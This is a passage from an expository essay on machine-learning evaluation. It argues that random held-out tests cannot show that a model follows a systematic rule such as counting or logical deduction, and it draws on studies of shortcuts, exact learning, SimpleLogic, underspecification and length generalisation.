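A determined search might find such a subset in any data, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation on another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost none. The reversed subset ranged from 6% of one dataset of drawings and photographs to the three-quarters for X-rays. The reversal did not appear when they ran vision-language models on the selected images without further training. They caution that this is not evidence that those models are more robust, because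 the models may already have seen the public datasets.

They favour the explanation that many models rely on shortcuts, which are ways of answering that work on the test data without the intended rule. A model that identifies animals partly by daylight backgrounds will do well on any new set with many daytime photographs. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, worked out when a change of distribution reveals that a model relies on such features, and found that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they checked still showed the line, which suggests that the shortcuts still work on those datasets. If so, some of the evidence for the line comes from tests that don't reveal whether a model relies on shortcuts.

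The theory by Miller and colleagues requires the change in distribution to be unrelated to the models, and they note that the linear relationship can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses the change. A tester checking for counting is much like that adversary. If she suspects that a model estimates number from the total area of the objects, she will show it seven small cups and four large ones. A correlation measured on changes that weren't chosen to expose a weakness does little to predict how the model will perform on her test.

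Language model rankings are less stable to begin with. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the rankings agreed. The average τ was 0.52, which means two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time. Two mathematics benchmarks agreed only slightly more, with a τ of 0.55.

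When the researchers gave every model the same training for each benchmark before testing, the average rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of pairs. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement on the two mathematics benchmarks with a method that needs no training data. Much of the disagreement therefore came from some models being better prepared for particular tests. The more stable ranking is useful to a company that plans to train a model further for its own task, but it describes how good the models could become rather than what they can do now.

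Even rewording the questions can change a model's measured accuracy. Jo and Wilson gave seven language models 20 natural rephrasings of each benchmark question. Accuracy on the original wording was systematically too high for some models and tasks and too low for others, and correcting for this could change the models' ranking.

### Why a ranking is enough to choose a model

Someone choosing a model needs to know which of the available ones will do best. A ranking is enough for this even if every score falls by 12 points in use, because the same model is still the best choice. If someone has already measured other models on the new data, the buyer can also use a line fitted to those results to forecast a model's new accuracy from its test score. Each change in the data needs its own measurements because the slope varies. Recht and colleagues found a slope of 1.69 for their new version of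 CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for their new version of ImageNet.

None of this requires any of the models to have learned a rule. Suppose model A is right on every picture of up to four objects, B on every picture of up to five and C on every picture of up to six, and all three are wrong on anything larger. C is right on every picture that B gets right, and B is right on every picture that A gets right, so no choice of test pictures can reverse their order, although a test without pictures of five or six objects would give a tie. The ranking is stable, and a shop that wants the best of the three should buy C.

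If 5% of the benchmark's pictures show more than six objects, C scores 95% but fails on every picture of seven objects. A systematic rule for counting has to give the right answer for every valid picture, a standard known as exact learning. C's stable first place is no evidence that it meets that standard.

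## Why a random sample cannot single out a rule

A system that scored 100% on a random test might seem to meet that standard. But it could have a fault like C's and still get every question right, if the test happened to contain no picture that exposed the fault. The argument goes like this:

1. A systematic rule fixes the right answer for every valid input, including inputs that hardly ever turn up.
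2. Two systems can give the same answers on almost all the inputs that are likely to turn up, and different answers elsewhere.
3. A random test consists mostly of likely inputs, so it may contain few or none of the inputs on which the two systems differ.
4. If it contains none, both systems get the same score, and the score cannot show which of them follows the rule.

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to tasks that have a rule of this kind, such as arithmetic and logic, but not to image or speech recognition. The examples below therefore assume that the objects are easy to recognise and that only the counting can go wrong.

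### A system that stops at ten

Suppose system A correctly counts any number of objects in a picture, while system B counts correctly up to ten and answers "ten" for anything above that. Such a fault is plausible, since the best system Agrawal and colleagues built could never give a number missing from its list of a thousand answers.

Suppose also that one picture in 1,000 shows more than ten objects. The chance that a random test of 1,000 pictures contains none of them is

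$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$

so in about 37% of such tests A and B both score 100%. In another 37%, the test contains exactly one such picture and B scores 99.9%. On a real benchmark, one wrong label in the answer key could cause a gap of that size.

If two systems differ on a share p of the inputs, a test of n random items contains none of those inputs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance of including at least one requires about 3/p items. That is 3,000 pictures for B, but it would be 300,000 if only one picture in 100,000 showed more than ten objects.

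A bigger test would reveal B's limit, but not that of every similar system. If no picture in the test shows more than 14 objects, a system that can count only to 14 still gets everything right. A perfect score on 1,000 pictures does imply, with 95% confidence, that a system is wrong on no more than about 0.3% of pictures from the same source, but B meets that condition even though it cannot count to eleven.

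A system can do well with much less knowledge than B. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. The only rule is that nobody may use a full column. A model that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move whenever every column has room. On a board with 1,000 rows, its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

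They found something similar in models they trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route between two intersections. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. The models' route planning broke down when the researchers added detours.

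### Average loss and worst-case loss

György and colleagues use two measures of loss that separate A from B. The average loss is the expected error R(f) that held-out testing estimates. The worst-case loss, the counterpart of Hernández-Orallo's worst-case performance, is the largest loss on any valid input:

$R^*(f) = \sup_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \ell(f(x), y(x))$

Here 𝒳 is the set of valid inputs, y(x) is the right answer to x, and ℓ is again 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. (The original formula also covers questions with several right answers.) A has a loss of 0 on both measures. B has an average loss of 0.001 and a worst-case loss of 1, the same worst-case loss as a program that always answers "two".

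Exact learning, a term that goes back to Dana Angluin's 1988 work, aims for a worst-case loss of 0. This loss does not depend on how often each input comes up, so a system that reaches 0 is right on every possible distribution. György and colleagues think developers of general-purpose systems already want this without saying so, because they cannot know which questions people will ask.

The paper's central theorem is about learners, meaning procedures that turn examples into a trained system. Suppose the true rule is one of a set H of candidate rules, and the learner gets n random examples with the answers that the true rule gives. For any two candidates, the disagreement region is the set of inputs on which their answers differ. Let p be the probability that a random input falls in this region, for the two candidates that differ least. Then

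$n < \dfrac{1}{2p} \;\Rightarrow\; \max_{h \in H} P(\text{the learner does not return } h) \ge \dfrac{1}{4}$

With fewer than 1/(2p) examples, every learner fails at least a quarter of the time on at least one of the candidate rules.

Suppose none of the n examples falls in the disagreement region of two rules. Both rules then give every example the same answer, so the learner sees identical data whichever rule is true. It must return the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. The probability that no example falls in the region is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − np and therefore more than 1/2 when n is below 1/(2p). The learner's chances of failing on the two rules then add up to more than 1/2, so one of them must be at least 1/4. For A and B, p is 0.001 and the threshold is 500 examples.

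Pictures with more than ten objects are rare, and one might think that the whole problem comes from neglecting rare inputs. György and colleagues give an example in which every input is equally likely. Each input is a pair of numbers, written with m binary digits each. One rule answers yes if the first number is greater than the second, and the other answers yes if it is greater than or equal to the second. The two rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which has probability

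$P(\text{the rules differ}) = 2^{-m}$

With four digits, 16 of the 256 possible pairs are equal, and a small sample will include some. With ten digits, the probability that a random pair is equal is 1 in 1,024, about the same as for A and B. With 20 digits, it is about one in a million. A learner then needs more than 500,000 random examples before the theorem stops applying, and a random test of 1,000 pairs has a 99.9% chance of containing no equal pair.

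Both rules are simple, and each answers yes about half the time. The examples come evenly from the whole input space, so gaps in the training data, which researchers often blame for failures, are not the cause here. Telling the two rules apart takes far more examples than being right on average. If d is the total number of digits in the pair, the number of examples needed to tell the rules apart grows as 2 to the power of d/2, while the number that guarantees an average error below 1/d grows roughly as d².

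### From learners to testers

The theorem is about finding a rule from examples, but the same reasoning applies to a tester who has a finished system and wants to know which rule, if any, it follows. If no test item falls in the region where A and B differ, both systems give identical answers, and any verdict based on those answers is wrong for one of them. With 1,000 random pictures, none falls in that region 37% of the time. Whatever method the tester uses, the verdict will be wrong at least 18% of the time for one of the two systems.

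In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) trained a network called the Neural GPU to add numbers by learning from examples. Their trained models got more than 99% of random additions right, even on numbers much longer than those in training, and a single wrong digit counted as a failure. But most of the models failed when a carry had to pass through many digits, as it does in 999,999,999 + 1. On random binary numbers, the chance of a carry running for k steps is 2 to the power of −k, so a random test will almost never include a carry of more than 20 steps. Adding training examples with 20-step carries usually fixed the failures on 20-step carries but not on 30-step carries.

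Unlike the learner in the theorem, a tester can choose the items. She can distinguish "greater than" from "greater than or equal" by asking about 7 and 7, and she can expose B with a picture of eleven cups.

Well-chosen examples help learners as well. György and colleagues prove this for a maximum-margin classifier, which draws a straight boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. For any rule that such a boundary can express on d binary digits, some set of at most 2d + 2 examples is enough for the classifier to learn the rule exactly. For two 20-digit binary numbers, that means at most 82 examples instead of half a million. The set has to suit both the rule and the learner, and György and colleagues expect that a neural network would learn very little from the same 82 examples.

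Choosing good test items is harder when nobody knows what the rival rules are. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained networks on 60,000 images of three coloured handwritten digits, in which the hue of the ink went with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks disagreed with the labels based on shape for 26% of the edits, as often as labels based purely on hue did. In the original images, labels based on hue and labels based on shape never differed, so p is zero for the two rules and no random test from that source can tell them apart, however large it is.

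Their solution is to list the candidate explanations of a network's behaviour, make an edit for which the candidates predict different results, and discard those that predicted wrongly. After an average of 13.6 edits per image, the remaining candidates made the same prediction for every permitted edit. Those predictions are guaranteed to be correct if the true explanation was on the list. If it was not, the guarantee can be false, with no warning. In one group of such cases, 20 more random edits exposed 69% of the false guarantees, so some random items are worth keeping even in a carefully designed test.

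### SimpleLogic

In SimpleLogic, an experiment from 2022, the test data covered every possible problem and still gave the wrong impression. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, wanted to know whether a neural network could learn to reason from examples. They made the task as clean as they could. Each problem gives some facts about Alice and some if-then rules, and asks whether a further statement follows. For example:

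- Alice is frail.
- If frail, then helpless.
- If helpless and kind, then proud.
- Is Alice proud?

The answer is no, because nothing establishes that Alice is kind. The adjectives come from a list of 150, and their meanings don't affect the answer. A problem has 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, each with at most three conditions. Solving it takes zero to six steps of reasoning. A simple procedure solves all of these problems: apply every rule whose conditions hold, add the results to the facts, and repeat until nothing new appears.

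The network was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. To check that BERT could do the task, the researchers set its parameters by hand to carry out this procedure. The hand-built version solved every problem of up to ten steps, so lack of capacity could not explain a trained BERT's failure on these problems.

They then generated problems in two ways. In the rule-priority method, a program picks facts and rules at random and works out which statements follow. In the label-priority method, the program decides at random which statements are true, then picks facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic. Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems with each, split them into training, validation and test sets, and trained BERT on each kind separately and on a mixture of the two. They also tested the mixture-trained model on a variant of label-priority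 data in which true statements tend to have more alternative proofs. The table gives percentage accuracy by number of reasoning steps.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
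| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-priority variant | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

The model trained on rule-priority data averages 98.6% across the seven depths when tested on rule-priority problems. It gets 57.3% on six-step label-priority problems, where guessing would get about 50%. The model trained on label-priority data gets only 53.0% on two-step rule-priority problems but 69.2% on six-step ones. A system that worked through the steps would do better on two-step problems than on six-step ones. Training on both kinds of data did not help with the variant, even though it differs only slightly from problems in the training data.

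The held-out scores did show a slight sign of trouble, because the models were not quite perfect even on the kind of problem they were trained on. Most of them would have failed if the pass mark had been 100%. But few people would conclude that a model had not learned to reason if it scored 99% on a test that covers the whole space.

A neutral random sample would not help. Zhang and colleagues calculated that if every possible problem were equally likely, more than 99.99% would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules, because there are far more possible large problems than small ones. Someone has to decide how often each size should appear, and each choice produces a different distribution.

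### Statistical features that belong to the task

To explain these failures, Zhang and colleagues looked for simple properties of a problem that help predict its answer, which they call statistical features. One is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so the answer to problems with many rules tends to be yes. In the rule-priority data, the answer is yes for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of problems with 80 rules. A model could do fairly well on the problems with 80 rules by answering yes without reading the rules.

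To test whether BERT used the number of rules as a clue, the researchers discarded problems until that number no longer helped predict the answer, for problems with up to 80 rules. On six-step problems, the model trained on the original rule-priority data scored 95.5% on the original data and 88.3% on the balanced data. Training on the balanced data instead raised accuracy on six-step label-priority problems from 57.3% to 68.1%. The number of rules therefore accounts for some of the failure, but most of it remains.

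The paper gives two reasons why nobody can remove every such feature. The first is that there are too many to list. They include the number of facts and the average number of conditions per rule, because a rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one. The second is that some features may be too complicated for a person to think of.

The other reason is that balancing requires generating many more problems than the researchers keep. Balancing the number of rules up to 80 meant generating ten times as many problems as they kept, and going up to 110 would have taken more than 100 times as many. Combinations of features are harder to balance. Of the problems with 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer yes. This rises to 97.5% among those whose average rule length also falls in a certain narrow range, and to 99.1% among those that also have exactly 58 rules. Only 0.9% of this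 last group have the answer no, and a balanced set needs 50%, so the researchers would have to generate about 56 times as many problems as they keep to balance this one combination.

Careless data collection can also give answers away, but these features follow from logic itself, so any ordinary way of generating problems will include them. Counting problems have similar features, since more objects usually cover more of a picture.

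*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) re-examined the rule-priority data and found that the answers correlated strongly with both superficial features, such as the number of times a word appears, and structural ones, such as how the rules connect. Balancing the data weakened these correlations considerably, but according to the paper, a network may still exploit more complicated ones.

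### Later experiments on other models

Other researchers have found the same pattern with different models and kinds of logic. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022) trained models to spot contradictions in sets of sentences such as "All p are q", "All q are s" and "Some p are not s". Models trained on random sets did best on contradictions that involved a chain of two sentences and failed on longer chains. Models trained on random sets selected to be hard did best on chains of five and worse on both shorter and longer ones. This suggests that they had not learned a general method, because a method that works on chains of five should also work on chains of three.

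Random generation also tends to produce easy problems. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) points out that one can often tell quickly whether a random set of logical statements is consistent. In a well-known type of logic problem, hard cases appear only when the ratio of statements to variables is close to a critical value. A random test can therefore contain thousands of problems, very few of which require much reasoning.

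György and colleagues repeated the SimpleLogic experiment with a decoder-only model, the type of network behind today's chatbots. They trained one version to answer directly and another to write out each step before answering. The version that wrote out its steps did far better than BERT had. After training on rule-priority problems alone, it had an accuracy of 1.0 on new rule-priority problems and 0.999 on label-priority ones. BERT's collapse therefore does not show that neural networks in general cannot learn to reason. But even the model that scored 1.0 on problems from its training distribution made mistakes on problems from another distribution.

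*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested much larger models on logic problems and varied the names of the variables, which should not affect the answer. On the deeper problems, OpenAI's o1 model scored 97% when the names were single letters and 90% when they were random strings of 20 characters. GPT-4o fell from 68% to 55%. These models are now old, and some of their errors came from miscopying the long strings, so the drop is weaker evidence of statistical shortcuts than the SimpleLogic results. Still, a test that used only single letters would not have revealed it.

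### Does training favour the real rule?

A critic could object to treating A and B as equally serious possibilities. "Count the objects" is a simpler rule than "count the objects, but say ten if there are more than ten". If training tends to find simple solutions, a system with a perfect score has probably learned to count, and B is only a theoretical worry.

Some recent results support the critic. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that, on a task of following a chain of links, a simple transformer (the type of network used in language models) learns to move along the chain step by step even when training rewards only its final answer. The proof requires the training data to include enough easy examples.

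In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) got small networks to learn arithmetic exactly by training them on records of an expert program at work. The records showed each symbol the program read, the symbol it wrote and where it moved next. For binary addition, 25 records were enough. The researchers used these records instead of question-and-answer examples because Gold proved in 1967 that no method can identify every computable function from such examples alone.

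However, the rule that looks simplest to a person may not be the easiest for a network to learn. Price and colleagues trained the same model for decimal addition 1,121 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. 94% of the models broke down at carries of between seven and nine digits, although most people would say that carrying a digit as far as necessary is simpler than carrying it about eight places and then going wrong. Only about 5.5% lasted to 33 digits or more, and the best reached 112. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* describes shortcuts as typically the low-complexity option, which dominates the early direction of training. A preference for simplicity can therefore favour the shortcut over the rule.

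Sometimes the rival rules are equally simple. György and colleagues show that many standard networks have no bias toward "greater than or equal" over "greater than". Swapping the two numbers in every training example, and swapping yes and no, turns data from one rule into data from the other. A network that treats both positions and both answers alike must therefore learn both rules equally well, so it needs about as many random examples as the theorem requires, even if only one of the rules is of interest.

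Systems trained the same way can also get nearly the same benchmark score but differ greatly on a specific type of question. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on questions such as whether "the lawyer visited the doctor" follows from "the doctor visited the lawyer".

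D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same kind of variation in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Arbitrary choices such as the random seed had little effect on a model's held-out score but changed how it behaved on tests designed to probe it. They call such training underspecified because several different solutions fit the data and score equally well, and which one training produces depends on chance.

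The critic may still be right about a particular system. But then the reason to believe that it counts lies in what people know about its training, or in further tests, and the held-out score would have been the same for B. Papazov and colleagues did not rely on a score either. They tested pairs of numbers made of one repeated digit, because random tests had missed the Neural GPU's failures on such inputs. They also extracted an explicit program from each trained network and proved that it always does what the expert program does. (For the networks themselves, the proof needs some assumptions about numerical stability, which they checked by experiment.)

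### Do rare errors matter?

If only one picture in 1,000 shows more than ten objects, B is right 99.9% of the time, which is accurate enough for most shops. György and colleagues similarly accept that developers who keep fixing failures on one benchmark after another may end up with systems that look consistent for nearly all practical purposes.

The objection is correct for the shopkeeper as long as the pictures stay the same. But if a warehouse installs the same system and 30% of its pictures show more than ten boxes, accuracy drops from 99.9% to 70%. Someone who knew that B stops at ten could predict this drop without a test, but the score alone is not enough to predict it.

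Rare errors also add up when people use a system often. A system that answers ten million questions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong makes 10,000 mistakes a day. György and colleagues worry most about systems that act on their own, where a single mistake could be catastrophic even if the average error rate is low.

They acknowledge that the exact standard has a practical drawback. Confirming by testing alone that a network compares two 20-digit binary numbers correctly could mean trying all 2⁴⁰ pairs, about a trillion. For most systems, nobody has a proof to use instead. A tester can still look for errors where a wrong rule would be most likely to produce them. A few pairs of equal numbers would distinguish the two comparison rules better than a hundred thousand random pairs.

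## Generalising beyond the training range

Testing a system on inputs that differ from its training data is a good way to find errors caused by a wrong rule. Such inputs can differ in more than one way.

### Interpolation, recombination and extrapolation

Interpolation means answering correctly on new inputs that resemble the training examples, such as a new photograph of four cups after training on many pictures of three, four and five. Recombination means answering correctly when familiar parts appear in a new combination. Extrapolation means answering correctly outside the range met in training, for example on 60 cups when training stopped at 49. Kuhnle, who credits Marcus with the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation, uses "extrapolation" for new combinations as well. It helps to keep the two apart, because some systems can recombine but cannot go beyond their range. (Freiesleben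 and Zezulka use the word differently, for the step from one benchmark score to scores on other benchmarks.)

Kuhnle illustrates recombination with red squares. A tester sets a picture generator to leave red squares out of the training set but include red circles and blue squares, so a system can still learn "red" and "square" separately. The tester then asks the system about red squares. A system that has learned the two concepts should answer correctly, but one that has only learned a list of particular coloured shapes will not.

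The basic case of extrapolation in counting is the step from n to n + 1. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) state the principle that if a number word stands for sets of n things, the next word in the list stands for sets of n + 1. Children learn the numbers up to about five one at a time, then infer this principle and apply it to the rest. Someone who understands it can count 51 objects without having seen 51 objects together, as long as they know that 51 comes after 50.

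A random split tests only interpolation, because shuffling gives the training and test sets the same mix of examples. If five of 10,000 pictures show a red square, an 80/20 split has a 0.2⁵ chance, or about 0.03%, of putting all five in the test set. If only one picture shows a red square, it has a 20% chance of landing in the test set, where it is one of 2,000 pictures. The same is true of the picture with the most objects.

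Testing whether a model generalises beyond its training range requires someone to decide what training will leave out. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) leaves out longer sequences. In its task, five entities each hold one of five states, pairs of entities swap states, and the model has to work out which state each entity ends up with. Training uses 2 to 10 swaps. One test uses new sequences of the same lengths, which is all that a random split would provide, and three others use 11–19, 20–40 and 40–80 swaps. Each range gets its own score, so a bad result on long sequences is visible even when the model does well on short ones.

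Kuhnle argues that real applications need extrapolation, partly for reasons of efficiency, though he concedes that one could question this. Twenty colours, fifty shapes and thirty numbers make 30,000 combinations from only 100 parts, and few training sets would cover every combination.

### Stones on a Go board

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a small vision-language model and controlled which numbers appeared in its training data. It learned to count black stones in pictures of a 19 × 19 Go board, and to count a given character in a text of 361 characters. The texts contained up to 99 of the character, but the pictures showed only 0 to 49 black stones. Each board also had white stones, whose number differed from that of the black stones by up to 30, so the model could not judge the number of black stones from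 the total area covered. The researchers kept training the model on texts while it learned from pictures, so that it would not forget how to count to 99.

The model was always right on pictures with 0 to 49 stones and never right on pictures with 50 to 99. In text, it was perfect up to 99 and failed abruptly from 100. It would have scored 100% on held-out tests drawn from the training ranges for both pictures and text, so those tests would not have revealed either failure.

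The pictures with 50 to 99 stones partly test whether the model can combine skills it had learned separately. It could already write "75" after reading a text that contained the character 75 times, and it could recognise black stones, but it had never had to answer "75" for a picture.

To find out where the failure happened, Pang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal numbers to predict whether each point on the board held a black stone. They trained it only on boards with up to 49 stones, then counted the points where it predicted a stone. This count matched the true number up to 120. The model therefore represents every stone on boards far more crowded than any in training. But the researchers did the counting, so this result does not show that the model represents the total anywhere.

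They also checked that the model uses what the probe detects. When they hid up to four stones from its attention on boards within the training range, its answer almost always fell by exactly the number hidden. With five hidden, this happened about three-quarters of the time.

A comparison task gives better evidence about the total. The model had to say whether a picture contained as many stones as a text contained characters. It had practised with pictures of up to 49 stones. With 50 to 99 stones its accuracy stayed above 70%, against 50% for guessing, although it declined in the upper part of that range and dropped to chance from 100. The model could therefore compare some quantities that it could never name. Pang and colleagues call this robust awareness of quantity, which seems generous, because a model that knew the answer 40% of the time and guessed the rest would also score 70%.

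When the model was wrong, it tended to answer 49, the largest number in its training pictures, or a small number such as 5 or 6, or to give no answer. Pang and colleagues looked for the attention heads (units that each weight the input in their own way) that the model needed for each task. In 73.58% of cases, none of the heads it needed to count stones were also needed to count characters. They conclude that the model has separate senses of number for pictures and text, which are not connected for quantities it has not been trained on.

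To see whether a large model has the same trouble, they tested Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL-32B on 6 × 6 boards with up to 20 black stones, asking it to reason step by step. Its accuracy on pictures dropped above five stones, was close to guessing above eight, and approached zero by 15. Its accuracy on text stayed above 50%. A probe again recovered the number of stones, with an average error below 0.1, and the information remained at least 99% accurate through the first 40 layers of the language part.

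This supports their account of where the failure happens, but it is weaker evidence about training ranges. Qwen3-VL was almost certainly trained on pictures of 12 objects, so 12 stones may not be outside its training range. It was also the only large model in the study, because the other open models they tried could not count reliably even below ten. Their conclusion that more data alone will not solve the problem therefore rests on one tiny network and one large model.

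### Adding three-digit numbers

A random split can test a model on cases it has never seen without testing anything new that matters. For example, there are 10,000 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, from 00 + 00 to 99 + 99. If a team trains a model on 8,000 of these sums and tests it on the other 2,000, the model has seen none of the test sums. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, explains why this test is still easy.

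Column addition needs only 200 local rules. Each takes two digits and an incoming carry, and gives a digit to write and an outgoing carry. In 49 + 07, the units column has 9 and 7 with no incoming carry, so the rule is to write 6 and carry 1. The tens column has 4 and 0 with an incoming carry of 1, so the rule is to write 5 and carry 0. Each rule applies in the tens column of at least 45 of the 10,000 sums, so the chance that a random split puts all of a rule's sums in the test set is negligible.

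Shintani wrote a program that collects these rules from the training sums and looks them up. A second version also uses the fact that the order of the two numbers makes no difference. The table shows the accuracy of both versions on a random split and on four splits that deliberately leave something out of training.

| Missing from training | Lookup | Lookup, either order |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random 80/20 split) | 100% | 100% |
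| Some pairs of units digits | 0% | 85.0% |
| Some combinations of tens digits and carry | 0% | 70.1% |
| Long runs of carries | 0% | 0% |
| The reverse order of sums in training | 9.1% | 100% |

The lookup program uses a reasonable method, ordinary column addition, but its table may have gaps. Its perfect score on the random split means that the training sums supplied every rule the test sums required.

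Shintani then trained very small versions of GPT, the type of transformer behind ChatGPT, on all 10,000 sums, so that no local rule was missing. One model got 92% of two-digit sums exactly right. When the same sums had an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049 + 007, it got 0.08% right. Including the longer format in training raised accuracy on these to 44%, but accuracy on new three-digit sums such as 241 + 320 stayed at 0%.

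Part of the reason is that the largest sum of two two-digit numbers is 198, so the hundreds digit is always 0 or 1 in training. The rule "write 1 if there is a carry and 0 otherwise" is right for every training sum but wrong for 241 + 320. Shintani found that the models treated the hundreds digit this way. Training on examples that targeted the error reversed this preference, while the same amount of extra practice on familiar sums did not. The retrained models got the top two digits right in 31% to 69% of three-digit sums, depending on the type. But when they did, they got both lower digits right less than 10% of the time.

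Several more rounds of targeted training, with a somewhat larger model, raised accuracy on the hardest sums to 82%. Most of the remaining errors were in the tens digit, which tended to be too low when no carry came out of the tens column and too high when one did. These models are far too small to support many conclusions about current systems, which add three-digit numbers easily. But they show that a model can have several separate faults and still score 92% on the range it was trained on.

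The trouble with longer formats may also explain some of the Go-board model's errors on text from 100 onwards. The model writes its answers digit by digit, and 100 is the first number with three digits, so some of these errors may come from writing the answer rather than from counting. This explanation is less likely for the failure on pictures at 50, because the model was already writing "50" correctly for texts.

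### Counting longer sequences

Length generalisation is a model's ability to work on sequences longer than those it was trained on. How well a model does this depends on its architecture and on what it has to output.

Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state, so one more object means one more update. This suits the step from n to n + 1, but some designs lose the advantage. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) points out that certain linear recurrent networks hold a graded quantity that drifts as the sequence grows. They cannot count in a cycle, so they cannot even track whether a number is odd or even. In *On Subquadratic Architectures*, Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) had better results with xLSTM, a recent design based on the LSTM network. It solved counting and state-tracking tasks on sequences much longer than those it was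 trained on.

Chang and Bisk trained models on counts up to 50 and tested them on 51 to 100. With a single layer, an LSTM generalised perfectly, and so did a classic recurrent network, except that it was slightly worse at keeping separate counts of several symbols. Three newer recurrent designs, including Mamba, did much worse. Chang and Bisk suspect that the cause is their simplified update, which allows faster training but makes the state less flexible. LSTMs seem to have a built-in bias towards counting. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) found that LSTM-based models could learn to count perfectly from a single training example.

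Transformers take in the whole sequence at once and average over it, which is the difficulty that Zhang and colleagues met with two identical cats. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, worked out what this costs in the simplest case, where one attention layer counts the spaces in a text that ends with a special marker. The marker is part of the average, so the number is not completely lost. If the marker weighs as much as γ spaces and the text contains only spaces, the spaces' share of the average is n/(n + γ). The layer multiplies this share by a fixed number α and rounds the result:

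$\hat{y}(n) = \alpha \cdot \dfrac{n}{n + \gamma}$

Each extra space raises the share by less than the one before. With γ = 1, the second space raises it by 0.167 and the hundredth by only 0.0001. Multiplying by a fixed number cannot make these steps equal. But a very large γ makes the first steps almost equal, and rounding can then remove the small remaining error.

For example, if γ = α = 20,000, the formula gives 99.50 for 100 spaces, which rounds up to 100, and 100.49 for 101 spaces, which rounds down to 100. For 1,000 spaces it gives 952. This layer is right for every number up to 100 and wrong for every number above it, so it would get a perfect score on a test that used only texts with up to 100 spaces.

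Shaffy and colleagues prove that γ must grow with the square of the longest text's length, so counting to 1,000 takes a γ about 100 times as large as counting to 100. The layer can avoid this by choosing its answer from a list of numbers, but it must then store a separate entry for each number. Attention that sums instead of averaging has neither problem and can count exactly at any length. These results describe what one layer can compute, whether or not it learns to do so in training. Real transformers have many layers.

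Some counting tasks are easier for transformers. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, trained four-layer transformers on strings of a's and b's and tested them on strings up to three times as long. The models were at least 93.8% accurate at detecting whether a string had more than k a's, for every k tested from 2 to 64. But when the task was to detect whether the number of a's was even and no greater than 2k, accuracy on the longest strings fell from nearly perfect at k = 2 to 74.2% at k = 64.

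This fits a hypothesis that transformers generalise to longer inputs when the task has a short description in a particular formal language. In that language, "more than 64" has a short description, but the description of "even and at most 128" has to list every even number from 0 to 128. The "more than 64" task also requires much less than counting, since the model only has to output yes or no.

Chang and Bisk trained their transformers to output the number itself. In theLMs' plainest version of the task, three of the five types of transformer scored 100% on counts up to 50 and 0% on counts from 51 to 100. Including the list of numbers up to 100 in training did not help. The models learned to reproduce the list but still could not use it to count.

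Chang and Bisk then changed the task so that the models only had to recombine what they had learned. They trained the models to count one symbol up to 100 and another up to 50, then tested them on counting the second symbol beyond 50. They compare this to someone who has counted 100 bananas but never as many as 100 apples. The five types of model, each with four layers, scored between 69% and 100%.

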